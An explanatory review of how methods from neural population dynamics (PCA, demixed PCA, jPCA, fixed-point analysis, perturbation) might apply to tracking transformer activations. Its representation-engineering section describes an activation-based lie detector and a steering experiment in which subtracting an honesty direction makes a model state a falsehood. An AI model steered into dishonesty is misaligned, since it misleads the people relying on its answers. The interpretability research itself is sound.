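# Tracking the trajectories of language-model activations with methods from neural population dynamics

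## Background: language-model activations and the population view of the brain

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which change at every stage of its computation. Trajectory tracking means treating such a list as a point in a space and following the path it takes. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers describe the joint activity of many neurons in the same way. The term covers a family of methods, which differ in what they count as one step of the path (a layer, a word, or a stage of reasoning) and in what they measure along it, such as its bends or its distance from the path that another kind of input produces.

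### What a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Researchers call a token's vector at a given layer an activation, or hidden state.

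A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the token's activation at layer l, and f is the computation that the layer performs. The running sum is called the residual stream. The formula leaves out two details that matter later. First, f differs between layers because each has its own learned weights. Second, f includes a step called attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens, so the correction for one token also depends on their activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

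A researcher can follow the activations in this architecture along two obvious paths. A depth trajectory follows one token through the layers, and a token trajectory stays at one layer and moves from token to token. The formula describes the depth trajectory, so some researchers treat that trajectory as a dynamical system. It does not describe the token trajectory, because the model does not compute a token's activation by adding something to its neighbour's.

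### Representation engineering

A single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of what neuroscience could offer AI safety research, cites estimates that between 0% and 35% of the units in a language model respond to a single identifiable concept, while the rest respond to several. Concepts may instead be represented by patterns across many units, and such a pattern is a direction in the space of activations.

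In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built a research programme on this possibility, with two parts, reading and control. To read honesty, for example, they gave a chat model the same true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They recorded the model's activations as it responded and subtracted one set from the other. The subtraction largely cancels out the topic of each statement, leaving mostly the effect of the instruction. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and kept the first direction as their "reading vector". To score new text, they took the dot product of this vector with the model's activation. Typically 5 to 128 examples were enough.

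The honesty vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with more than 90% accuracy on held-out examples. Summing its scores over the middle 20 layers produced a lie detector that scored each token. The detector also responded when the model wrote about the consequences of lying, and a similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless output. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that such an indicator may not reliably track intent.

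Control uses the same direction to change the model's behaviour. A vector added to activations for this purpose is called a steering vector. When Zou and colleagues subtracted the honesty vector, a model that had correctly placed the world's highest mountain in the Himalayas placed it in the United States instead. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding the reading vector raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 35.9% to 42.4%. A "contrast vector", which they computed for each input by running it under two opposed prompts, raised accuracy to 54.0% but took more than three times as much compute. The difference suggests that one fixed direction misses something that varies with the input.

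A direction in a model's activations can classify inputs accurately yet have little effect on the model's behaviour when researchers alter it. Researchers commonly find such directions with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. Zou and colleagues compared several methods in an experiment on utility (how good or bad a described situation is). A direction from logistic regression, a standard probe, classified scenarios most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. An accurate probe therefore shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, plotting a trajectory through the activations does not by itself show that the model uses the information in it.

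All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts correspond to directions. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much stronger support for its weak form, that some features are linear, than for its strong form, that all are. Their counterexample to the strong form is a network trained on a board game, in which researchers found a highly non-linear representation of the board. They also note that the vectors for a concept change from one layer to the next, which hints at movement across layers.

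### Two views of the brain

Zou and colleagues justified their programme with a contrast between two views in cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes through nerve cells and their connections. Its adherents explain mental abilities the same way, by specifying which neurons connect to which and what each one does to the signal. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, starts from the activity of a whole population of neurons. Its adherents describe a space of possible activity patterns and explain cognition as movement within that space or as a transformation from one space into another.

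A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift left or right, and must report the direction with its eyes. In a Sherringtonian explanation, motion-sensitive neurons pass their signals to neurons in another area, which add them up until the total crosses a threshold. A Hopfieldian explanation plots the activity of a population on two axes, one for the strength of the motion and one for the choice, and describes the path the activity takes towards one choice or the other. Both descriptions can be true of the same brain, so the disagreement is about which one explains the behaviour. A Sherringtonian may accept that the path exists but hold that the wiring explains it, while a Hopfieldian may accept the wiring but consider it a detail of implementation.

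In AI, the counterpart of the Sherringtonian view is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into circuits of connected units. Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering as the missing counterpart of the Hopfieldian view. They also argued that a purely circuit-based account cannot be right, because networks keep working surprisingly well when experimenters remove entire layers. This evidence does not rule out such an account, because a network with several redundant circuits for the same job would also keep working. Mineault and colleagues report that redundancy does prevent experimenters from removing a behaviour by deleting units.

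The workshop announcement *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why neuroscientists turned to populations of neurons. New devices can record from many neurons at once, and single-cell activity has failed to explain many cognitive phenomena. The motor cortex is a good example of this failure. Researchers could correlate single neurons there with features of a movement, but they never agreed on what the neurons represented (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, 2020). Some favoured high-level quantities such as hand velocity, and others thought that the activity drove the muscles more directly.

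Researchers also had to explain why an animal's arm stays still while the animal prepares to reach, since the neurons active in preparation are also active in movement. Older theories held that preparatory activity stays below a threshold or is blocked by a gate. Later recordings favoured a different explanation, in which the population's activity varies during preparation mainly along combinations of neurons that seem to have no direct effect on the muscles, and during movement along combinations that do. Analysing one neuron at a time could not have revealed this pattern. The review *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019) described a trend towards treating populations as the essential unit of computation in the brain.

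### State space, trajectory and attractor

Researchers describe the activity of a population by giving each recorded neuron its own axis. If three neurons fire 1, 2 and 0 times in ten milliseconds, the population is at the point (1, 2, 0). The space of all such points is the state space. Each successive ten-millisecond interval gives another point, and the path through these points is the trajectory. The same procedure works for a hundred neurons, using a hundred axes.

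Vyas and colleagues ask what moves the point, and they write the answer in the form that physicists use for any system that changes over time:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

The vector x is the current state, dx/dt is its rate of change, and u is the external input. The function f is the rule that determines the rate of change from the state and input. In a brain, f reflects the wiring and the biophysics of the cells. A frictionless pendulum is a simple example. Its state is its position and velocity, f is its law of motion, and u could be a push with a finger. The pendulum follows different trajectories when released from different heights, but f stays the same. Researchers hope to find f for a neural circuit because it would describe all the circuit's trajectories, including those that no one has recorded.

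With friction, the pendulum comes to rest at the bottom of its swing and returns there after a small push. A state, or set of states, with this property is called an attractor. Attractors are of interest as a mechanism for memory because a population that returns to its earlier state after a disturbance preserves whatever that state encodes. The review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes latent trajectories as accounts of how population states evolve, and attractor-like dynamics as candidate mechanisms that constrain this evolution. Several trajectories ending near one another are consistent with an attractor, but to establish one, a researcher needs evidence that the system returns after something displaces it.

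### Principal component analysis

No one can draw a path through 4,096 dimensions, so researchers usually compress the data first, and PCA is the usual tool. Take two units, A and B, at four successive moments:

| Moment | Unit A | Unit B | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | +2.8 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | +2.8 | +1.4 |

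Both units average 5. PCA subtracts the averages and finds the direction in which the four points spread out most. This direction, the first component, is the diagonal on which A and B rise together, and it accounts for 80% of the total variance. The second component must be at right angles to the first, so it is the diagonal on which one unit rises while the other falls. It accounts for the remaining 20%. Keeping only the first component replaces two numbers per moment with one and loses that 20%.

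The loss can mislead, however. Moments 1 and 2 coincide on the first component, so the activity appears unchanged even though both units changed. Vyas and colleagues therefore treat plots in two or three dimensions as an aid to intuition and insist that any quantitative analysis use enough dimensions to explain all or nearly all of the variance. PCA also ignores order, so it would return the same two directions if the four moments were shuffled. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* points out that estimating a smooth path over time takes more specialised methods.

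A few dimensions often capture most of the variance in real neural recordings. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* averaged each neuron's activity just before a reach, separately for each target, and ran PCA on the averages. The first component explained 58% of the variance in one monkey and 81% in the other, and the first six together explained 95% and 96%. Averaging raises these percentages because it removes much of the variation between repeated reaches to the same target.

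### From directions to paths

Representation engineering adopted the Hopfieldian focus on populations, but much less of its focus on movement. The standard procedure of Zou and colleagues pools individual activations, extracts one direction per layer and applies that direction at every token. The resulting scores form a curve over time, but only along a single coordinate, so they omit any movement at right angles to the chosen direction, just as the first component in the table omits the step from moment 1 to moment 2.

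They plotted trajectories for scenarios of high and low utility, using the top two principal components at each token, and the two groups followed visibly different paths. They called this experiment illustrative and returned to using directions for their measurements. They also acknowledged that functions with several steps might need a more involved procedure than collecting separate vectors.

A year later, little of this had been done. Mineault and colleagues listed dynamical systems analysis, along with methods used to map neural wiring, among those "seldom applied in AI interpretability", and recommended that researchers try them. But they also wrote in their roadmap that transformers "don't have a natural state-space interpretation", and they expected the tools to suit other architectures better, such as state-space models, which carry a running state from token to token. This is a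 serious objection. Many brain circuits are recurrent, meaning that their output feeds back into them, so the same rule acts on the state repeatedly, as dx/dt = f(x, u) requires. A transformer applies a different f at each layer, once per token. Anyone who uses the equation for a transformer therefore has to decide what counts as time and whether a single rule is a fair approximation.

In other respects, a language model is far easier to study than a brain. Neurons are noisy, and even the best recordings in mammals cover only a small fraction of them, which is why many neuroscience methods are designed to recover a signal from poor data. In a model, researchers can record every activation without noise and repeat a run exactly. They can also shift an activation by a known amount at any layer and track the effect through later layers.

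## How neuroscientists analyse population activity

Neurons are noisy, so neuroscientists usually start by averaging the recorded activity. They then look in the average for the directions of greatest variance, for directions that separate one stimulus from another, or for a rule that predicts where the activity will go next. Two other methods go beyond the recorded activity. Fixed-point analysis requires the system's equation, which researchers have for an artificial network, and a perturbation experiment requires a way to push a living brain's activity off its path.

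### Averaging over trials

In a typical experiment, an animal performs several versions of a task, called conditions, many times each. One condition might be a straight reach to a target, and another a curved reach to the same target. Neuroscientists line up the repeats of each condition on a shared event, such as the start of the movement, count each neuron's spikes in short intervals and average the counts across repeats. Smoothing the averages gives a firing rate for each neuron, in each condition, at each moment.

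These averages fit in a table with one row per neuron and one column per combination of condition and moment. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) built such tables from recordings of the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. Their largest had 218 rows and covered 108 kinds of reach over 200 milliseconds, sampled every 10 milliseconds, giving about 2,200 columns. Each column is a point in a space of 218 dimensions, and the successive columns for one condition are its trajectory. PCA then replaces the 218 rows with a few (here six) and keeps one column per condition and moment.

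Averaging also lets researchers combine neurons that they never recorded together. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons from two monkeys. They recorded most of these in separate sessions, so their plots of population activity combine responses recorded at different times.

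Averaging across trials removes anything specific to a single trial. If activity jumps abruptly from one state to another at a different time on each trial, the average changes gradually, and the plotted path runs through states that the population never occupied. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more elaborate methods, some of which can estimate a path for a single trial. Gaussian-process factor analysis does this by assuming that the path is smooth, and LFADS by training a recurrent network to generate the recorded activity from an inferred starting state.

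PCA on averaged data gives a compact picture that is often hard to interpret. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. There were 12 conditions, one for each combination of the first vibration's six possible frequencies and the two possible decisions. The first six principal components captured 69% of the variance, but they mostly reflected changes over time, and several mixed the effects of the stimulus and the decision.

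### Separating the task from the passage of time

Targeted dimensionality reduction starts from the task variables. Mante and colleagues developed it for a version of the moving-dots task in which the dots were also coloured. A cue indicated whether the monkey should judge the direction of motion or the colour, so the same dots could require different answers.

The researchers first use PCA only to reduce noise, keeping 12 components. They then use linear regression to estimate how strongly each unit's firing depends on the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the context (whether the monkey had to judge motion or colour). This gives each unit one coefficient per variable. Each variable's coefficients across all units form a direction in state space. The researchers make these four directions orthogonal and plot each condition's average trajectory along them, so each axis corresponds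 to a known variable.

As a monkey accumulated evidence, its prefrontal activity drifted along the choice axis towards one of the two answers. The activity also arced away from that axis, along the motion or colour axis, and came back by the time the dots disappeared. The size of the arcs contradicted a common theory that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. In one monkey, strong motion that the animal had to ignore produced a larger arc than moderate motion that it had to judge, although only the moderate motion had much influence on its choices. The motion results were evidence against early filtering in both monkeys, but the colour results were evidence against it in only one monkey and were ambiguous in the other.

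A single axis per variable misses much of the population's activity. When Kobak and colleagues applied this approach to the vibration data, the stimulus and decision components together explained only 22% of the variance. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, later found that the prefrontal code for these variables occupies several dimensions, and that steady accumulation early on gives way to rotation. More fundamentally, the axes come from correlations and leave out interactions among the variables, so it is uncertain whether activity along them helps drive behaviour, as *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025) points out. Linear probes in language models have the same weakness.

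Demixed PCA is a compromise between the two approaches. It looks for components that each depend on one task variable, as in targeted dimensionality reduction, while preserving as much of the data as possible, as in PCA. The idea is to split the activity into parts before compressing it. Take one neuron that responds to two stimuli at two moments:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 1 | 2 | 6 |
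| Stimulus 2 | 4 | 12 |

The overall average is 6. Averaged over the stimuli, the rate is 3 early and 9 late, so the time part is −3 early and +3 late. Subtracting the overall average and the time part from each rate leaves −1 and −3 for stimulus 1, and +1 and +3 for stimulus 2. Across both stimuli and both times, the squares of the time part sum to 36 and those of the remainder to 20. Time therefore accounts for 64% of this neuron's variance, and the stimulus, including how its effect grows over time, accounts for 36%.

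Kobak and colleagues split the activity of the whole population in this manner into a part common to all conditions, a stimulus part, a decision part, a part for the interaction of stimulus and decision, and noise. For each part except the noise they look for two matrices, D and F, that minimise

‖X(part) − F D X‖²

X is the full table of activity, and X(part) is the same table with only that part left in. D reduces the full activity to a few numbers, and F converts them back into firing rates. Ordinary PCA uses the same axes for both steps and reconstructs all of X as closely as possible. Separate axes help because the direction that best distinguishes the stimuli can differ from the direction along which the responses to them are spread out. The minimisation problem has an exact solution, but with many neurons the method can fit noise, so Kobak and colleagues penalise complicated solutions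 and set the strength of the penalty by testing on held-out data.

### jPCA and the rotation of motor cortex

These methods describe the path that activity takes, and Churchland and colleagues wanted to explain it. They proposed that preparing a reach puts the population in motor cortex in a starting state, and that a fixed rule then determines how its activity changes. If so, the current state should predict its own rate of change, and the rule should be the same for every reach. On the alternative view, neurons represent features of the movement, and their firing at any moment should follow from those features. Churchland and colleagues looked for rotation because oscillating activity drives rhythmic movements such as swimming and walking, and a population that oscillates moves in loops through its state space, as a pendulum does when its position is plotted against its velocity.

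The input to jPCA is the averaged table. At each moment the researchers subtract every neuron's average over all conditions, which is the time part in the example above. They reduce the data to six principal components, take the differences between successive states as an estimate of dx/dt, and find the one matrix M that best satisfies

dx/dt = Mx

for all conditions and moments together. The matrix must be skew-symmetric, which means that flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry. In two dimensions this leaves a single free number, ω:

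dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

With ω = 2, a population at (3, 4) has a velocity of (−8, 6). Their dot product is 3 × (−8) + 4 × 6 = 0, so the velocity is at right angles to the line from the origin to the state. This also holds for every other skew-symmetric matrix M. The dot product of x and Mx is xᵀMx, a single number, so transposing it leaves it unchanged. But the transpose is xᵀMᵀx, which equals −xᵀMx, so the dot product must be zero. The state therefore stays at the same distance from the origin, and in two dimensions it travels round a circle at ω radians per second. In six dimensions the motion combines rotations in up to three planes. jPCA outputs the plane with the fastest rotation and the trajectories projected onto it.

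Real activity does not rotate perfectly. Suppose that an experimenter measures the following states and velocities in two kinds of reach:

| Reach | State | Velocity | Rotational prediction | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | (−5, 10) | (0, 10) | (−5, 0) |
| B | (3, 4) | (−11, 2) | (−8, 6) | (−3, −4) |

For each reach, we multiply x₁ by the second velocity component and subtract x₂ times the first. The best ω is the sum of these results divided by the sum of the squared distances from the origin, which is (50 + 50) / (25 + 25) = 2. The squared velocities sum to 250 and the squared errors to 50, so rotation explains 80% of the squared velocity. An unrestricted matrix with the rows (−1, −2) and (2, −1) explains all of it, because it also captures the activity's movement towards the origin as it turns. Churchland and colleagues measured how much of the linear dynamics was rotation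 by making the same comparison between the best skew-symmetric matrix and the best matrix of any kind.

In their recordings, the skew-symmetric matrix fitted the data nearly as well as the unrestricted one. The state turned in the same direction for every condition, even for reaches in opposite directions and for both kinds of curved reach. The single jPCA plane captured 28% of the variance on average, and the two or three planes with rotations together captured 50–70%. Two monkeys had also learned to reach fast or slowly according to the colour of the target. In fast reaches, the state turned slightly more slowly than in slow ones, at 8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 against 13.5 in the other, and the loops were larger. If the neurons represented the movement, their activity should have unfolded faster in the faster reaches.

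Churchland and colleagues then applied jPCA to simulated neurons whose firing depended on the hand's velocity or on a mixture of its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. These populations matched the real ones in size and noise but showed no consistent rotation, and neither did the activity of the monkeys' muscles. Yet a model with two internal rotations could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, which makes it plausible that a rotating population generates non-rhythmic movement. The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the model had five adjustable parameters for each condition.

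### What a rotation proves

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed the table of 218 units and 108 reaches and proposed a simpler explanation. If one neuron's firing follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle. More generally, neurons that peak one after another produce a curved path, and if the order is the same in every condition, all the paths curve the same way.

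The recorded neurons fired in a roughly constant order. When Lebedev and colleagues divided them into early, middle and late thirds and plotted the average activity of the three groups, they obtained a family of similar curves. The curves barely changed when they shuffled the conditions separately for each neuron, which destroys any coordination specific to a particular reach.

Lebedev and colleagues also simulated 218 neurons with bell-shaped responses of random height, each peaking one millisecond after the one before. Nothing else about the simulation resembled motor cortex. jPCA produced circles from it, provided the whole sequence started 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions. When all the neurons peaked together, the circles disappeared. Finally, they used ordinary regression to turn the monkey data into a circle and a figure of eight. Weights fitted on half of the conditions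 reproduced both shapes in the other half, although a figure of eight is not a plausible mechanism of the motor cortex.

The simulation's result depends on the delay, because subtracting the average over conditions removes any sequence that is identical in all of them. Without a delay, jPCA returned only noise from both the simulation and the shuffled recordings. This helps explain why the original study reported no rotations in its shuffled controls. Lebedev and colleagues therefore showed that a sequence with varying onsets is enough to produce rotations, but not that varying onsets caused the rotations in the monkeys, where Churchland and colleagues had aligned the data to the start of the movement. Lebedev and colleagues reply that the subtraction is arbitrary, and that without it jPCA gave circles for every data set that contained a sequence. Churchland and colleagues had defended the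 subtraction as the cautious choice, since a rotation common to all conditions offers only one view of the underlying process.

Their objection to the interpretation is harder to answer. The same activity can be described as both a sequence and a rotation, and a sequence can arise in many ways. One neuron may drive the next, both may receive a common input at different delays, or they may belong to successive stages of processing. According to Lebedev and colleagues, jPCA would show rotations even in neurons pooled from different monkeys, which no circuit connects. A rotation alone therefore cannot establish that the motor cortex generates its activity by an internal rule. Lebedev and colleagues report that Michaels and colleagues (2016) also obtained rotations from a simulated sequence, but still judged that a dynamical system explained the real data better than tuning to movement did.

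Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, had already offered a general test for such by-products. They generated surrogate data, artificial recordings that keep the real data's averages and its correlations across time, neurons and conditions, but are otherwise random. If a method finds as much structure in the surrogates as in the real recordings, those simpler features are enough to explain it. In motor cortex, a linear rule of motion fitted the real recordings better than it fitted the surrogates, which makes it less likely that smooth, correlated firing is enough to produce the result. A sequence could still produce it, because the surrogates preserve correlations over time and correlations among neurons separately, and a fixed order of firing is a relationship between the two.

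Other papers have also proposed competing explanations for the rotations. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) attributes them to waves of activity travelling across the neurons. It also lists uses of jPCA far outside the monkey motor system, including studies of mouse auditory cortex. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), seven monkeys corrected the position of an arm after a mechanical load had displaced it by about 3 centimetres. Both motor and somatosensory cortex showed rotations, as expected if signals from the limb helped to shape the activity. Churchland and colleagues had noted that such feedback could not account for roughly the first 150 milliseconds of activity in their task, because the hand had not yet moved.

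### Fixed points

When researchers know a system's equation, they can study the system without relying on the paths it happens to take. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a method for doing this in trained recurrent neural networks. They write the network's equation as dx/dt = f(x) and search for states where f(x) is zero or nearly zero. To find them, they start from many states and adjust each one to minimise ½‖f(x)‖². A state where the minimum is zero is a fixed point, and the network stays there unless something disturbs it.

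The next step is to find out what happens nearby. Very close to a fixed point x*, almost any smooth rule is approximately linear:

dx/dt ≈ J(x − x*)

The matrix J, the Jacobian, contains the effect of a small change in each unit on the rate of change of every other. Its eigenvectors are directions along which a small displacement grows or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue gives the rate. A negative eigenvalue means that the displacement dies away, and a positive one that it grows. An eigenvalue of zero means that it stays. (Complex eigenvalues add rotation.)

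The rule dx/dt = x − x³ is a simple one-dimensional case. It has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1, and the eigenvalue at each of them is the rule's slope, 1 − 3x². The slope is −2 at −1 and 1, so both are attractors. At 0 it is +1, so the slightest push sends the state towards one attractor or the other. A system like this can store a choice between two options. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, trained a network to remember two bits and found four attracting fixed points, one for each combination. Adding a constant input made two of the four disappear, so a network's fixed points depend on its input.

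Mante and colleagues used fixed-point analysis to find a mechanism for their monkeys' behaviour. They gave a recurrent network motion, colour and context as inputs and trained it on a similar task without specifying how to solve it. The trained network reproduced the main features of the prefrontal trajectories. However, activity along its motion and colour axes persisted until the inputs stopped, while in the monkeys it faded earlier.

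For each context, they found a row of fixed points along the choice axis. Each point had one eigenvalue close to zero, whose eigenvector pointed towards the neighbouring fixed points, and the other eigenvalues were all strongly negative. The activity therefore returned quickly to the row if pushed off it, but stayed wherever it was along the row. This is an approximate line attractor, and it can add up evidence because each new piece moves the state a little further along the row, where it stays.

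The network also had to ignore the irrelevant input, which reached it at full strength. A two-dimensional rule shows how this is possible. Let a be the position along the line attractor and b the distance from it. In the motion context the rule is da/dt = 5b and db/dt = −5b. In the colour context the sign of the first equation changes, to da/dt = −5b. A pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a pulse of colour moves it to (1, −1):

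| Context | After a motion pulse, the state settles at | After a colour pulse, the state settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

At first, both pulses push the state equally far along the line. As b decays to zero, the state returns to the line, which doubles the effect of the relevant pulse and cancels that of the irrelevant one. Mante and colleagues gave the name "selection vector" to the direction that determines the outcome. In this example, it is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context, and a pulse's lasting effect is its dot product with that vector. In their network, too, the selection vector changed with the context, while the line attractor kept nearly the same direction.

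This shows how a brain could solve the task, but not whether the monkeys' brains solve it that way. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear rules with external inputs directly to monkey prefrontal recordings. They found that two mechanisms described the recordings equally well, one in which the context changes the internal rule and another in which it subtly alters the inputs. Incomplete recordings make the mechanism harder to identify. Dinc and colleagues estimate from theory and simulation that thousands of neurons may be enough to decode what a population currently represents, but that predicting its trajectory over seconds may take millions.

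### Perturbation

Perturbing neural activity and observing the response can distinguish between explanations that fit the unperturbed trajectories equally well. Inagaki and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex*, did this in mice that had to remember during a delay whether to lick left or right. During the delay, activity in a frontal motor area moved towards one of two end points, depending on the upcoming lick. Two separate attractors could produce these trajectories, but so could a system that accumulates a signal along a line.

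The two possibilities predict different responses to a push. On a line attractor, a state pushed along the line stays at its new position. With two separate attractors, the state returns after a small push, but a large one can make it settle at the other attractor. Under the rule dx/dt = x − x³, a state pushed from 1 to 0.3 returns to 1, while one pushed from 1 to −0.3 settles at −1.

Inagaki and colleagues delivered the push with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons that have been given light-sensitive proteins. After a brief disturbance, the population usually returned to the end point it had been approaching. Occasionally it moved to the other one, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction. These errors are informative because a steady external signal could also pull activity back to its original course, but would not carry it to the opposite end point and hold it there.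 We can't tell from the return which cells are responsible, because connected brain areas that the light did not reach could help to restore the activity.

### A line attractor in networks that read reviews

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) applied fixed-point analysis to language. They trained recurrent networks to read reviews one word at a time and judge whether each was positive or negative. They then searched for fixed points, linearised the networks' update rule around them and found an approximate line attractor, although the networks could in principle have used their many dimensions for a more complicated computation.

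The position along the line was a running score of the review's sentiment. Positive words pushed the state one way, negative words the other, and neutral words had little effect. The state held its position between words, so its position at the end of the review gave the network's classification. The same mechanism appeared in several types of recurrent network and on several sets of reviews. It resembles the one that Mante and colleagues found in their network, with words in place of moving dots.

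A transformer has no single f to set to zero, so the analysis does not apply directly. Researchers can still look for a direction along which sentiment builds up in its token trajectories, but a line in the plot would not by itself be evidence of a line attractor.

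## Building a trajectory from a model, and what chance would produce

The states in a brain recording are naturally ordered in time. A transformer's activations form a grid, with one row per layer and one column per token, so a researcher has to decide which cells to join into a path. Random activations also trace paths, with a curvature and spread that researchers can calculate in advance. A measurement on a real model is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the value expected by chance for the same kind of path.

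### Layers, tokens and sentences as time

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a depth trajectory vertical and a token trajectory horizontal, which matches their directions in the grid. All the depth trajectories in one model have the same number of points, so different inputs are easy to compare, but models with different numbers of layers are harder to compare. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, compared models with 12, 22 and 28 layers by plotting each layer as a fraction of the total depth. This lines up the middle of one network with the middle of another, although the two may do different things there.

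Researchers also disagree about where the path starts. Pandey and colleagues start it at the embedding, the vector that a token has before the first layer. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses only the layer outputs. In a 12-layer model, including the embedding gives the path twelve steps instead of eleven.

For a token trajectory, the researcher has to pick a layer. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, used the last one. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, sampled five evenly spaced layers and reported the median. They also kept only every tenth token because the solutions were long, so each step spans ten tokens. Anderson let the model write an answer, then ran it again over the prompt and answer together to record the activations. The two runs give the same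 activations, apart from rounding, because each token's activations in these models depend only on that token and the ones before it. In a model such as BERT, they also depend on later tokens, so a token trajectory does not run forward in time.

Some researchers use a coarser time scale, with one state for each sentence or step of an argument. They take the activation at the sentence's last token or average the activations over all its tokens. The resulting path omits movement within sentences, but researchers can compare the third step of one solution with the third step of another.

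Pandey and colleagues average all the tokens of a prompt at each layer, which gives one depth trajectory per prompt. If the tokens vary independently, averaging shrinks the movement they do not share by a factor of the square root of the number of tokens. The prompts had 5 to 15 tokens, so this unshared movement could be 1.7 times as large in the shortest prompts as in the longest, even if every token moved equally far.

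### Scaling and alignment

Many researchers divide each activation by its length before comparing them, so that only direction counts, but this can change the shape of a path. The points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a straight line, but after each is scaled to length 1, they lie on a circle and the path through them bends by 32 degrees. Multiplying all the activations by the same number doesn't change the path's shape.

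The cosine between two activations has a different problem, which is that every pair looks similar if all activations share a large common component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Measures based on steps avoid this because subtracting one state from the next cancels the common component.

Token trajectories of different lengths also need aligning. To compare models trained to reason with ordinary ones, Gjølbye and colleagues had to find the corresponding part of each output. Reasoning models mark their thinking with special delimiters. For ordinary models, the researchers took everything before the first sign of an answer, such as the start of a code block. Any difference between the two kinds of model could therefore partly reflect where the researchers divided the output, so they also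 tested other rules for dividing it.

Another solution is to stretch one path to fit the other. Jaca and colleagues use dynamic time warping, which pairs up the points of two paths in order, lets one point pair with several, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Take the one-dimensional paths 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2. If we match them position by position, they differ by 1 at the second and third points, and the last point of the longer path has no partner. Dynamic time warping pairs the 0 in the shorter path with both zeros in the longer one and finds a distance of 0. The Fréchet distance, which they also use, allows the same kinds of pairing but minimises the largest gap instead of the sum. Both methods discard differences in timing, so they are unsuitable for testing whether one path moves faster than another.

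### Where the analogy with the brain weakens

If two trajectories follow the same rule dx/dt = f(x, u), reach the same state and receive the same input from then on, they must continue identically. This does not hold for language-model trajectories.

Each layer applies its own rule, so Jaca and colleagues call the system non-autonomous across depth. If layer 5 adds nothing at some state, that state is a fixed point of layer 5, but layer 6 may still move the activation away from it. A flow that looks smooth across layers also need not come from a single rule.

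Attention creates a further difficulty because one token's activation is only part of the model's state. Two tokens with identical activations at one layer can have different activations at the next because different words precede them. Jaca and colleagues define the state during generation as the hidden states of all the tokens in the context window, but analyse only the newest one. With 1,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per activation, a single layer holds about 4 million numbers, and each point on the trajectory includes a thousandth of them.

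One can keep the equation by treating the earlier tokens as the input u. But this input comes from the same network and changes at every layer, so researchers can't easily hold it fixed as they would a visual stimulus. Generation also introduces a sudden change at each token, because the model picks one token from its vocabulary and the next column of the grid starts from that token's embedding. A large step in a token trajectory may therefore reflect only that the new token differs from the last.

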